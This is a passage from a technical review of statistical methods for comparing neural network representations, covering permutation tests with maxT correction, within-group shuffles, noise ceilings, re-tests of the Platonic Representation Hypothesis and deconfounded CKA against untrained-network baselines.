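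Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't correct for the search over layers. At a 5% threshold, about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs will have a positive calibrated score, and the maximum will be one of them. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the problem by simulating models with 2 to 128 layers of independent random numbers and eight times as many units as inputs. The maximum calibrated score still rose with depth.

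Their correction puts the search inside the test:

1. Choose one random order of the inputs and apply it to every layer of model B.
2. Recompute the scores for all layer pairs and keep the highest.
3. Repeat K times, and compare the real maximum with the K null maxima, using the same formulas as before.

In the simulation, scores calibrated this way stayed flat at every depth. Statisticians call this calibration the maxT procedure, which Westfall and Young described in 1993. Using the same shuffled order for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighboring layers. Shuffling each layer separately would make the null scores less dependent on one another, which would raise their maximum and could cause the test to miss real similarity.

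The same approach works for other summaries, such as the average of the ten best pairs, and for other choices that a researcher makes by looking at the scores. For example, someone who tries three ways of averaging over tokens and reports the best result should repeat all three in every shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure with 500 shuffles to a new score, which compares the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs in each representation.

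Comparing many pairs of models requires another correction. At a 5% threshold, 204 unrelated model pairs would yield about ten false positives. Gröger and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among reported findings. Under that procedure, a lone real finding among 204 pairs needs a p-value of at most 0.05/204, which is only possible with at least 4,079 shuffles.

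### When the inputs are not independent

The p-value is valid only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that if the networks are unrelated, every re-pairing is as probable as the true one. Independently drawn inputs are exchangeable, but tokens from the same document aren't, because they share a topic and much of their context.

In an extreme case, two unrelated networks with 4,000 units each process 100 tokens from each of ten documents. Each network assigns a random vector to every document and uses it for all of that document's tokens. Debiased CKA excludes the 1,000 pairs of a token with itself but keeps the 99,000 ordered pairs of different tokens from the same document. Both networks have large inner products for these pairs, so the score is close to 1. Shuffling the tokens freely breaks up the documents and brings the null scores close to zero. The test therefore returns its smallest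 possible p-value, even though the networks share only the grouping of tokens by document.

The solution is to shuffle whole documents, keeping each document's 100 rows together and in order. The null scores are then close to 1 as well, and the evidence of similarity disappears. Since this shuffle keeps first tokens paired with first tokens, it also includes any similarity due to position in the baseline. It requires documents of equal length, so researchers may need to truncate them. A simpler option is to keep one row per document. Either way, the number of documents limits the test, however many tokens each one has, because four documents, for example, can be ordered in only 24 ways.

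Data recorded over time have the same problem. Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, studied models trained on EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Six people watched the same 180 minutes of a television series. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 10 seconds and compared the EEG models' activations with those of vision and language models given the same scenes. Adjacent windows tend to be alike in both sets of activations. A free shuffle destroys this smoothness, which sets the baseline too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one series in time relative to the other, wrapping the end around to the start. They applied each shift to all layers before taking the maximum.

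Neighbor overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and FEMBA, an EEG model in three sizes, increased with FEMBA's size, but the baseline from the shifted series rose at a comparable rate. All but one of the comparisons exceeded that baseline, so some of the similarity was real, but the excess did not grow consistently with size. A free shuffle would not have shown the baseline rising with model size, because its baseline for neighbor overlap on a given layer pair is always k/(n − 1).

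Ecologists have the same problem when samples from nearby places resemble each other. *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association* (2023) discusses how this autocorrelation raises the Mantel test's false positive rate.

### What a significant result shows

Rejecting the row-shuffle null shows only that the two models' responses to the same inputs are related, however weakly. With 1,000 independent inputs, even a debiased CKA of 0.01 is about seven standard deviations above zero. Nili and colleagues call above-chance similarity "a very low bar" for a computational account of a brain region, because many different models will clear it.

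The test also cannot show that model A is more similar to model C than model B is. Shuffling simulates no relationship, while the null hypothesis here is that A and B are equally similar to C. Nili and colleagues recommend bootstrapping when there are too few subjects to compare the models person by person. The researcher draws a new set of inputs from the original set, with repeats allowed, recomputes both similarity scores, and records the difference. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference would vary with other inputs of the same kind. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) leave out the distances between an input and its own duplicates, and confirm in simulations that the method estimates the variation well.

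### Shuffling within groups

A stricter test needs a null model in which the networks share only the uninteresting similarity. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) explains that the properties a shuffle preserves define the null hypothesis. A test for similarity beyond topic therefore preserves topic by re-pairing each input only with others on the same topic. The same method works for inputs that share a word, a length or a label.

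In a made-up example, eight sentences cover every combination of topic (cooking or law), tense (past or present) and polarity (affirmative or negative). Network A has one unit for topic and one for tense. Network B has units for topic, tense and polarity. Every unit outputs +1 or −1.

A unit's inner product is 8 with an exact copy of itself and 0 with any other unit here. The networks share two units, so the numerator of CKA is 8² + 8² = 128. The denominator is √128 × √192 ≈ 156.8, so CKA is 128 / 156.8 ≈ 0.82.

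Shuffling all eight sentences of network B freely gives an average CKA of √(2 × 3)/7 = 0.35, by the exact formula for the row-shuffle null. Shuffling only within each topic leaves the topic units perfectly matched, so they still contribute 64 to the numerator. A's tense unit matches B's tense and polarity units only by chance, and each of these two pairs contributes 10.7 on average. The average CKA is therefore 85.3/156.8 = 0.54.

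Shuffling never changes the denominator, so we can subtract the averages from one another:

| Part of the CKA score | 8 sentences | 80 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (average of free shuffles) | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Topic (added by shuffling within topics) | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Beyond topic (the rest) | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The right-hand column assumes ten sentences of each kind. With more sentences, the chance part nearly vanishes, and topic and tense each account for about half of the score, as they should for two shared units of equal size.

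A stricter permutation test needs more sentences to detect the same signal. With eight sentences, 1 in 105 free shuffles scores as high as the real pairing (p ≈ 0.01), compared with 1 in 9 shuffles within topics (p ≈ 0.11). The networks do share tense structure, but eight sentences are too few to show it once topic is held fixed. With 80 sentences, shuffles within topics would almost never reach the real score.

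The part of the score credited to topic includes the effects of everything that varies with topic, such as vocabulary. The rest may still come from something uninteresting, such as sentence length, unless the groups match on that too. Each added requirement makes the groups smaller, and an input alone in its group can't be shuffled. Matching on length also requires dividing it into ranges, and differences within a range can still raise the score.

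The property of interest must vary within each group. To test whether two models share a representation of deception, a researcher could write sets of honest and deceptive statements with closely matched wording and shuffle within each set. Shuffling the honest and deceptive statements separately would move any shared distinction between honesty and deception into the baseline.

### The noise ceiling

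A null model sets the bottom of the scale. The top can be below 1, because noisy measurements limit how high even a perfect model can score. Neuroscientists call this limit the noise ceiling, which Nili and colleagues define as the score the unknown true model would be expected to reach, given the noise in the data.

Agreement between subjects gives an estimate of the noise ceiling. Correlating each subject's dissimilarity matrix with the average over all subjects gives an upper bound, because the average includes that subject's own noise. Leaving the subject out of the average gives a lower bound, because the average of the others is an imperfect estimate of the true matrix.

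Suppose each of 12 subjects has a matrix equal to the true matrix plus independent noise of equal variance, so that any two subjects correlate at 0.50. The true matrix would then correlate with each subject's at √0.50, or 0.71. The ceiling's upper bound is 0.74 and its lower bound is 0.68. A model that scores 0.70 is therefore about as good as these data can show, while a model at 0.40 misses some of the structure the subjects share. If the best model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is low, Nili and colleagues advise improving the measurements before looking for a better model.

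Language models that read fixed text have no measurement noise, so an exact copy of a model would score 1. A more useful upper reference is the similarity between two training runs of the same model from different random starts. A score of 0.45 between two different models is nearly as high as this reference if the two runs score 0.50, but low if they score 0.95. The reference is not a strict limit, since two different models could in principle resemble each other more than two runs of the same one. It has to be computed with the same inputs, similarity score and search over layers as the comparison between the models.

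## The claim that models converge, before and after correction

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data and for different purposes. For example, an image and its caption are both partial records of one scene. On this view, a network that learns enough from either kind of record ends up representing the scene itself. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

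One argument for convergence is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Yamins and Nayebi have since proved a related result. If two networks solve a hard enough task with no spare units, and their final layers are the same up to a linear map, then so are all their earlier layers. The theorem doesn't establish whether today's very large models come close to meeting those conditions.

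### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of vision tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar it was to the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

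Both results depend on neighbor overlap. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues found only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

Even neighbor overlap was low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on 1,024 of the Wikipedia pairs. On average, the two models shared 1.35 of an input's ten nearest neighbors, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

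### The re-test with calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues repeated the picture–caption experiment with the calibration procedure from the previous section. They used 1,024 picture–caption pairs and compared 12 language models from three families (BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with 17 vision models from five families, for 204 model pairs. The ratio of layer width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so width bias was a serious concern. Like Huh and colleagues, they reported the highest score over all layer pairs, but they also repeated that search in every shuffle.

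For each measure, they then correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability ranking:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Correlation with capability, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
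| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes row covers only 48 model pairs, all with DINOv2 models, to save computation.

CKA and Procrustes are global measures, since they depend on the relations among all the inputs. After correction, their rise with capability shrank by about half or more, while the rise in neighbor overlap hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues found a similar split with 1,024 video clips and their descriptions. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability, while neighbor overlap rose only for the two largest of four video models. The two smaller models seemed to limit the score whatever language model they were paired with.

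Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. As models improve, their representations become more alike in which inputs are close together, but not in the overall layout. The researchers call this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. Two networks with identical distances between inputs must have identical neighbors, so the Platonic claim implies the Aristotelian one, but networks can share neighbors without sharing distances.

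All 204 model pairs scored significantly above the shuffled baseline with both CKA and neighbor overlap, so the table does not show that global similarity is zero. The re-test weakens only the claim that global similarity grows with capability, and the correlation of 0.45, though weaker than 0.86, is still positive.

### Calibration can hide a trend

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. Ordinary CKA's baseline varies with a layer's effective dimension. When each shuffle repeats the search over layers, the threshold therefore comes from the layer pair with the highest baseline, even if the highest real score comes from a different pair.

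Suppose the best layer pair of two small models has a CKA of 0.40 and a baseline of 0.10, and another layer pair has a lower score but a baseline of 0.20. The threshold is then about 0.20, and the calibrated score is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. In two larger models, the best layer pair has a CKA of 0.50 and the same baseline of 0.10, but the other pair's baseline is 0.40. The calibrated score falls to 0.10/0.60, or 0.17, even though the best layers became more similar. If we had calibrated the best layer pair on its own, its score would have risen from 0.33 to 0.44.

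The p-values are still valid in such a case, but comparing calibrated scores between models is problematic when their baselines differ. Neighbor overlap avoids this problem because its baseline is the same for every layer pair.

Shi and colleagues tested the argument on four language-model families. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models:

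| Family | Raw maximum over layers | Calibrated maximum over layers |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the highest baseline. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

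Their own evidence has weaknesses. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA rows cover only three model sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Even the trend that survived the re-test can depend on how researchers treat a few very large activations. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activation values before comparing models. Without the cap, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap.

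Debiased CKA should settle the matter, because its baseline is zero for every layer pair. Shi and colleagues prove that its scores barely vary under row shuffles, whatever the data, so calibration should hardly affect it. In their four families, calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06, but in the re-test its correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The re-test measures the trend across all language models, while Shi and colleagues measure it within families. Even so, it is hard to see how such a small threshold could erase a trend unless the raw scores were close to zero.

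### Neighbors agree better than distances

Gröger and colleagues support the local half of their hypothesis with a version of CKA that responds only to very close inputs. Its kernel is exp(−distance²/2σ²), with σ = 0.1. Raw scores were near 1, but for most model pairs they were no higher than the shuffled scores. The researchers infer that the networks place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances.

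This test may have had almost nothing to detect. Huh and colleagues scale every activation vector to length 1. According to Koepke and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between an input and its nearest neighbor in DINOv2 is then 0.80, which corresponds to a squared distance of 0.40. The kernel converts that distance to a similarity of e⁻²⁰, about two billionths. Nearly every input is therefore similar only to itself in both networks, so the score is close to 1 however one pairs the rows.

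You and colleagues ran a more informative test on the same 204 model pairs. They started from neighbor overlap and gave each shared neighbor a weight,

weight = exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ),

where a and b are its distances in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in the same network. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. At τ = 0.1, for instance, a mismatch of 10% reduces the weight to 0.39. The average calibrated score kept 86% of its original value at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and 6% at τ = 0.01. The rise with model size also flattened as τ fell.

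All three percentages fit an exponential distribution of mismatches with an average of roughly 17%. A mismatch of that size is large enough to reorder many of an input's neighbors, because distances among neighbors vary little. By the cosine similarities that Koepke and colleagues report, the typical distance to the ten nearest neighbors is about 19% longer than to the nearest neighbor in DINOv2 and 10% longer in OpenLLaMA.

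You et al. also dispute that the convergence is only local. Their score from the previous section, the overlap between spanning trees (the shortest networks of links between inputs), rises with model size too. Across the 204 model pairs, its rank correlation with neighbor overlap was 0.968. They conclude that models converge on global structure as well, if one compares which inputs are linked and ignores the distances. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

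That correlation may be so high because the two scores measure nearly the same thing. Shi and colleagues point out that a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. These made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language trees shared. The remaining links, which do carry global information, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

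Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training goals stretch distances while preserving their order. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified model of training, where two learners with different loss functions end up with the same order of distances but a CKA below 1. Real models don't seem to follow this pattern. For 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues fitted one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with the best curve that preserves order. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference, so the order of distances differs between the models too.

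### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev and colleagues propose a reason why neighborhoods match better than distances. Each input has a short list of attributes; a photograph might have "dog", "sand" and "sea". The list is the same for every network, but each network has its own direction for each attribute and its own weight for how much the attribute matters:

representation of x = A(z ∘ m) + noise.

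Here z has a one for each attribute of x and zeros elsewhere, and m holds the network's weights. The symbol ∘ multiplies the two entry by entry, and the columns of A are the attribute directions. If those directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of two inputs is approximately the sum, over the attributes they share, of the products of their weights. Inputs that share many attributes are then close together in every network, but how close depends on the network's weights.

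To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from language, text-embedding, image and multimodal models, and compared the extracted features on pictures and captions from the COCO dataset. Neighbor overlap was usually higher for the sparse features than for the original activations, especially between image and text models. This fits the theory, but other explanations are possible. For example, the researchers also dropped every feature active on more than 10% of inputs, which might raise the overlap by itself.

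They also found that subtracting a model's mean activation raised the overlap for every pair of models. In a separate test on single English words, language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The drop in overlap was proportional to one over the square root of word frequency, as it would be if models had noisier estimates of words they had seen less often.

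Bangachev and colleagues also question the re-test's account of width, because they doubt that calculations with independent random numbers apply to trained networks, which are highly structured. In their view, wider networks are more similar because they have room for attribute directions that interfere less with one another. However, Gröger and colleagues measured the baseline on real vision models, with the number of images fixed at 1,024, and found that it rose with width (a correlation of 0.88). Shuffling the images breaks the link between the two networks' attributes, so reduced interference cannot explain that rise. Width may raise both the baseline and, through reduced interference, the real similarity.

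### What the shared neighborhoods contain

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, which is not very local. Koepke and colleagues kept the same queries but searched for neighbors among up to 15 million inputs. With k = 10, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In their examples, most of the single nearest neighbors that still matched in the larger collections were near-duplicates, such as two crops of one picture. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models retained much more overlap, from 0.35 to 0.62. When k grew in proportion to the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable.

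The rise with capability also disappeared among a million inputs at k = 10 and returned when k covered the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently. Shi and colleagues obtained a similar drop on COCO, from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images. They attribute the drop at least partly to the finer scale. The two papers agree that the coarse overlap is stable and the fine overlap is low.

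Two networks can pass the row-shuffle test while sharing very little. Suppose the 1,024 inputs fall into 14 equal topics, such as sport, buildings and animals. Both networks keep each topic together but arrange the inputs within it at random and independently. Every input then has about 72 others on its topic, and its ten nearest neighbors in each network are in effect a random draw from them. The expected overlap is 10/72, or 0.14, about the same as the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. Shuffling the rows would reduce it to 0.01, so the result would be highly significant even though the networks share only the grouping into 14 topics. If k were always 1% of the inputs, the overlap would stay at 0.14 for a collection of any size.

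With k = 1, agreement on the 14 topics alone would give an overlap of 1/72, or 0.014, but Koepke and colleagues measured 0.058 in real models. So the networks must also agree on some smaller groups within topics, although these could still be categories, such as football clubs within sport.

Koepke and colleagues provide better evidence. They had an AI model write detailed captions for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into object classes, and computed RSA separately within each class so that differences between classes could not contribute. The score between vision and language models was 77–85% of the score between two vision models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the models share only categories. The figure fell to 51–58% when computed over all images at once. Longer captions raised the score only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text explains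 only part of the gap.

### Newer models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend holds for more recent language models. When they measured capability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, similarity to DINOv2 leveled off for models stronger than those in the 2024 paper. The trend partly continued when they instead used text prediction or HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

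Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of this leveling-off to the captions. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3. The correlation between neighbor overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with the careful human-written descriptions in the DOCCI dataset. Calibration did not change the DOCCI correlation. It was still 0.59 after another model had cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so noise in the captions seems to matter more than their length. Overlap on DOCCI exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbors out of 1,024, so their results concern the same coarse scale as the original ones.

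Captions can also affect the ranking of models. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of one scene. A model whose representations change a lot with the wording gets a lower raw score even if it captures the scene equally well. Correcting for this changed both the ranking of models and the apparent trends with model size.

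Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply to these critiques, though Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, a co-author of Huh's, for discussing their disagreements openly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection that would remain even if every score rose with capability. It argues that similar internal structure is not enough to establish that two models represent the same reality, because a spurious correlation could produce the same match.

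## Similarity that comes from the inputs and from untrained networks

Two photographs of a clear blue sky have nearly the same pixels, so almost any network, even one with random weights, will give them similar activations. Part of every network's Gram matrix therefore comes from the data, and this shared part makes any two networks look alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls the similarity among the inputs a confounder because it affects both networks and so creates a correlation between them that does not come from training.

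Adding inputs doesn't remove the baseline caused by similarity among the inputs, because that similarity is a real property of the data. Debiased CKA only measures its effect more accurately. The row-shuffle null can't isolate this effect either, because shuffling destroys the shared input structure along with everything else the two representations have in common. Two random networks therefore easily score above the null.

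### Why random networks agree

Take a wide layer that multiplies its input by random Gaussian weights and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function). If two inputs lie at an angle θ, in radians, the cosine of the angle between their outputs is close to

cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ) / π.

A random layer shrinks the angles between inputs but never changes their order. Inputs 90°, 60° and 30° apart come out about 71°, 52° and 28° apart. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, derived this rule and concluded that random networks roughly preserve the layout of their inputs. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, corrected a sign error in the 2015 paper's companion formula for distances. One random layer shrinks squared distances to between a quarter and a half of their original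 size, so a pair of inputs with more than twice the squared distance of another pair stays farther apart.

The formula for angles doesn't depend on the layer's particular random weights. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the general result that the units of a layer in a very wide random network behave like independent draws from a single Gaussian process, with one covariance for each pair of inputs. The architecture and the variance of the weights determine these covariances. Averaging over many units brings the Gram matrix close to them, so two networks with the same architecture and weight variance have nearly the same Gram matrix, even if their random weights are independent.

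Two random layers of finite width match imperfectly. Each layer's units are a sample from an infinite population, so the formula for sampled units in the section on small samples applies. With an effective dimension of 50 and many inputs, debiased CKA between the two layers is about 0.91 at 500 units and 0.99 at 4,000.

Depth complicates this because each layer makes the representations of different inputs more alike. Applying the formula for angles repeatedly gives two perpendicular inputs a cosine of 0.32 after one layer and 0.87 after ten. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (2022) notes that the remaining gap to 1 shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the depth. Centering removes what all the inputs have in common, but the remaining differences are small, and random variation between networks can be larger. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille,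 2026) shows that correlations between inputs survive to unlimited depth at only one critical combination of weight and bias variance. The similarity of two untrained networks therefore depends on how large their random weights are.

### Regressing out the inputs

To illustrate the problem, Cui and colleagues compared first-layer representations in ResNet-18, an image classifier, using 20 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. CKA was 0.99 between two copies of the network that they had randomized by adding large random noise to every weight, but only 0.95 between a network pretrained on ImageNet and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Their correction lowered the scores to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

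The correction, deconfounded CKA, has five steps:

1. Compute a Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs, such as pixel values.
2. Find the number α that brings αK₀ as close as possible to the network's Gram matrix K. By least squares, α is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of K₀ and K, divided by the sum of the squared entries of K₀.
3. Subtract to get the residual, K − αK₀. Do the same for the other network, with its own α.
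4. Set any negative eigenvalues of the residuals to zero. An eigenvalue of a Gram matrix measures the spread of the inputs along one direction, so it can't be negative, but subtraction can make it so.
5. Compute CKA between the two repaired residuals.

Deconfounded RSA uses distances in place of inner products and skips the fourth step, because a rank correlation works with any numbers.

Suppose eight sentences cover every combination of length (long or short), tense and polarity. Let L, T and P be the Gram matrices of three units that each output +1 or −1 for one of these properties. Length varies most in the raw data, whose Gram matrix is K₀ = 4L + T + P. Network A strengthens tense and drops polarity, so its Gram matrix is 4L + 4T. Network B strengthens polarity and drops tense, which gives 4L + 4P. L, T and P have the same norm and are orthogonal, so CKA is the cosine between the weights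 (4, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 4). It equals 16/32 = 0.50, all of which comes from length.

For both networks, α = (4·4 + 1·4) / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 20/18, or 1.11. The residuals are

A: −0.44L + 2.89T − 1.11P

B: −0.44L − 1.11T + 2.89P.

Setting the negative weights to zero leaves only tense in A and only polarity in B, so the corrected score is 0. If both networks had strengthened tense, the score would have been 1 before and after the correction. The correction can therefore keep a property of the inputs if both networks make it more prominent than it was in the raw data.

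### Where the correction works and where it fails

Cui and colleagues then tested whether each score could tell related networks from random ones. They compared an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. A related pair counted as identified if it scored above the 95% range of pairs of randomized networks. They randomized the networks in two ways, by adding large noise to the weights and by shuffling the trained weights within each layer. Each cell gives the share of related pairs identified with added noise, then with shuffled weights:

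| Block | CKA | Deconfounded CKA | RSA | Deconfounded RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 18% / 88% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 8% |
| 4 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
In blocks 5 to 8, deconfounded CKA never identified more than 4% of the related pairs, and the other three scores identified none. The correction clearly helps in the early blocks and does almost nothing in the later ones. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored well below the random pairs even after correction. Cui and colleagues suggest that ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes, so networks trained on them should differ in their deep layers. That would explain low scores for the trained pairs, but it doesn't explain why random pairs score so high.

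According to the theory of random networks, two wide random networks apply the same nonlinear function to the similarity of their inputs. The regression removes only the linear part of this function. The remainder is the same in both networks, so their deconfounded CKA is still 1 in the limit of infinite width.

Cui and colleagues tested whether similarity between representations depends nonlinearly on input similarity. In a pretrained ResNet-18, adding squares and higher powers of input similarity hardly improved the fit, except for a slight gain in the deepest layers. But a good linear fit does not guarantee a good correction, because CKA ignores the overall size of a matrix. If the linear term explains 99% of a Gram matrix, the corrected score depends entirely on the 1% left after that term is removed.

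They also tried regressing out the previous layer's Gram matrix instead of the inputs'. With shuffled weights, this raised the average share of pairs that deconfounded CKA identified from 51% to 62%, but with added noise it lowered the share from 50% to 45%. Deconfounded RSA improved in both cases. They acknowledge that this version discards everything a network has built up in its earlier layers.

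Small samples also inflate deconfounded CKA, because it uses the ordinary, biased estimator. With 20 images, two unrelated residuals with a recorded effective dimension of 8 would have an average score of 8/19, or 0.42, so the random pair's corrected score of 0.43 may be mostly chance similarity. The correction would need to include debiasing, which is awkward because repairing negative eigenvalues changes the diagonals.

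The correction matters most when the comparisons use different datasets, each with its own K₀. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian text, then compared each copy with the original on text in its own language. They expected the languages least like English to change the model most. The rank correlation between closeness to English and similarity to the original model was −0.23 with ordinary CKA, the opposite sign from the one expected, and 0.72 with deconfounded CKA. The correction barely helped (0.145, up from 0.139) when every comparison used the same images and the task was to predict which networks had similar accuracy on corrupted photographs.

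### Input similarity is hard to define for text

Images can be compared by taking inner products of their pixel values, but a language model's raw inputs are token IDs, which are arbitrary labels, so token 512 is no closer to token 513 than to token 9,000. A researcher could instead compare texts by counting shared words, which treats synonyms as unrelated, or by using word vectors from another model, which already contain a good deal of learned meaning.

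Wu and Khosla (2026) point out in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* that topic, vocabulary, syntax and meaning vary together in natural text, so regressing out any one of them removes some of the others. If two models have both learned to separate legal texts from recipes, for example, regressing out vocabulary would remove much of that similarity, because legal texts also share words. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the input structure is sometimes part of what researchers want to study, as in some neuroscience applications, and should then stay in the comparison.

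If two networks copy their inputs exactly, both residuals are zero and the corrected score is undefined (0/0). For networks that nearly copy their inputs, the score depends on the small deviations that remain.

Wu and Khosla change the inputs instead of subtracting anything. Their counterfactual RSA correlates model A's distances between original sentences i and j with model B's distances between original sentence i and an edited version of sentence j. If the score falls well below the ordinary RSA score, the models' agreement depended on something the edit changed. Among 16 language models, changes to logical scope (what a word like "not" or "every" applies to) lowered the score much more than changes to syntax, who did what to whom, or the surrounding discourse. A drop can also reflect how much an edit changes model B's representations, so comparing types of edits is fair only if the edits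 are of similar size.

They also computed RSA within groups of 50 sentences that shared some property. The score was 0.50 among paraphrases, about the same as the 0.48 across a varied set of sentences. Paraphrases have the same meaning, so their score must reflect differences in wording and grammar. Two language models can therefore have an RSA of 0.5 even if they don't represent differences in meaning in similar ways. The score was 0.33 among sentences that shared a grammatical form but varied in content.

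### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network provides another way to measure input similarity. Its activations reflect the inputs, the tokenizer and the architecture, but no learning. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares GPT models with brain activity using a regression that controls for the dissimilarity matrix of an untrained GPT, along with matrices for stimulus length and experimental block. Using an untrained network avoids having to choose a formula for text similarity. It may also remove some of the nonlinear effects that a linear regression on the raw inputs leaves behind.

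The more common approach is to compute the same score between two untrained networks and compare it with the score between the trained ones. For a fair baseline, the untrained networks should have the same architecture as the trained ones, because width, depth and residual connections all affect how input similarity passes through the network. They should have the same tokenizer, because it determines which texts share tokens. Their weights should also have a realistic scale. In block 3 of the ResNets, CKA identified none of the related pairs when the random networks had large noise added, and all of them when the random networks had shuffled weights.

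Shuffling a trained network's weights within each layer preserves their distribution, so comparing the trained network with the shuffled one isolates the effect of how training arranged the weights. A comparison with a freshly initialized network reflects everything that training changed, including the sizes of the weights. Both baselines should use the same estimator, the same pooling over tokens and the same search over layers, if any, as the trained networks.

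*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) controls for most of this by design. Its 25 trained models share a tokenizer and a GPT-2-small recipe, and differ only in their training text and random starting weights. The reference models have the same design with random weights. But the reference for representational geometry uses only two random models, which form a single pair, so it can't show how much the baseline varies.

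Similarity can be high even in untrained networks. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the overlap between subspaces of activations in four models that process both images and text. On noise inputs, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.99 with the trained weights and 0.62 to 0.74 with random weights drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02.

### Language models before and after pretraining

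The clearest comparison for language models comes from research on model theft. Several methods for detecting whether one model derives from another treat a high CKA between them as evidence that it does. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on seven models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, none of which derives from another. The study gave each model 200 inputs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last token.

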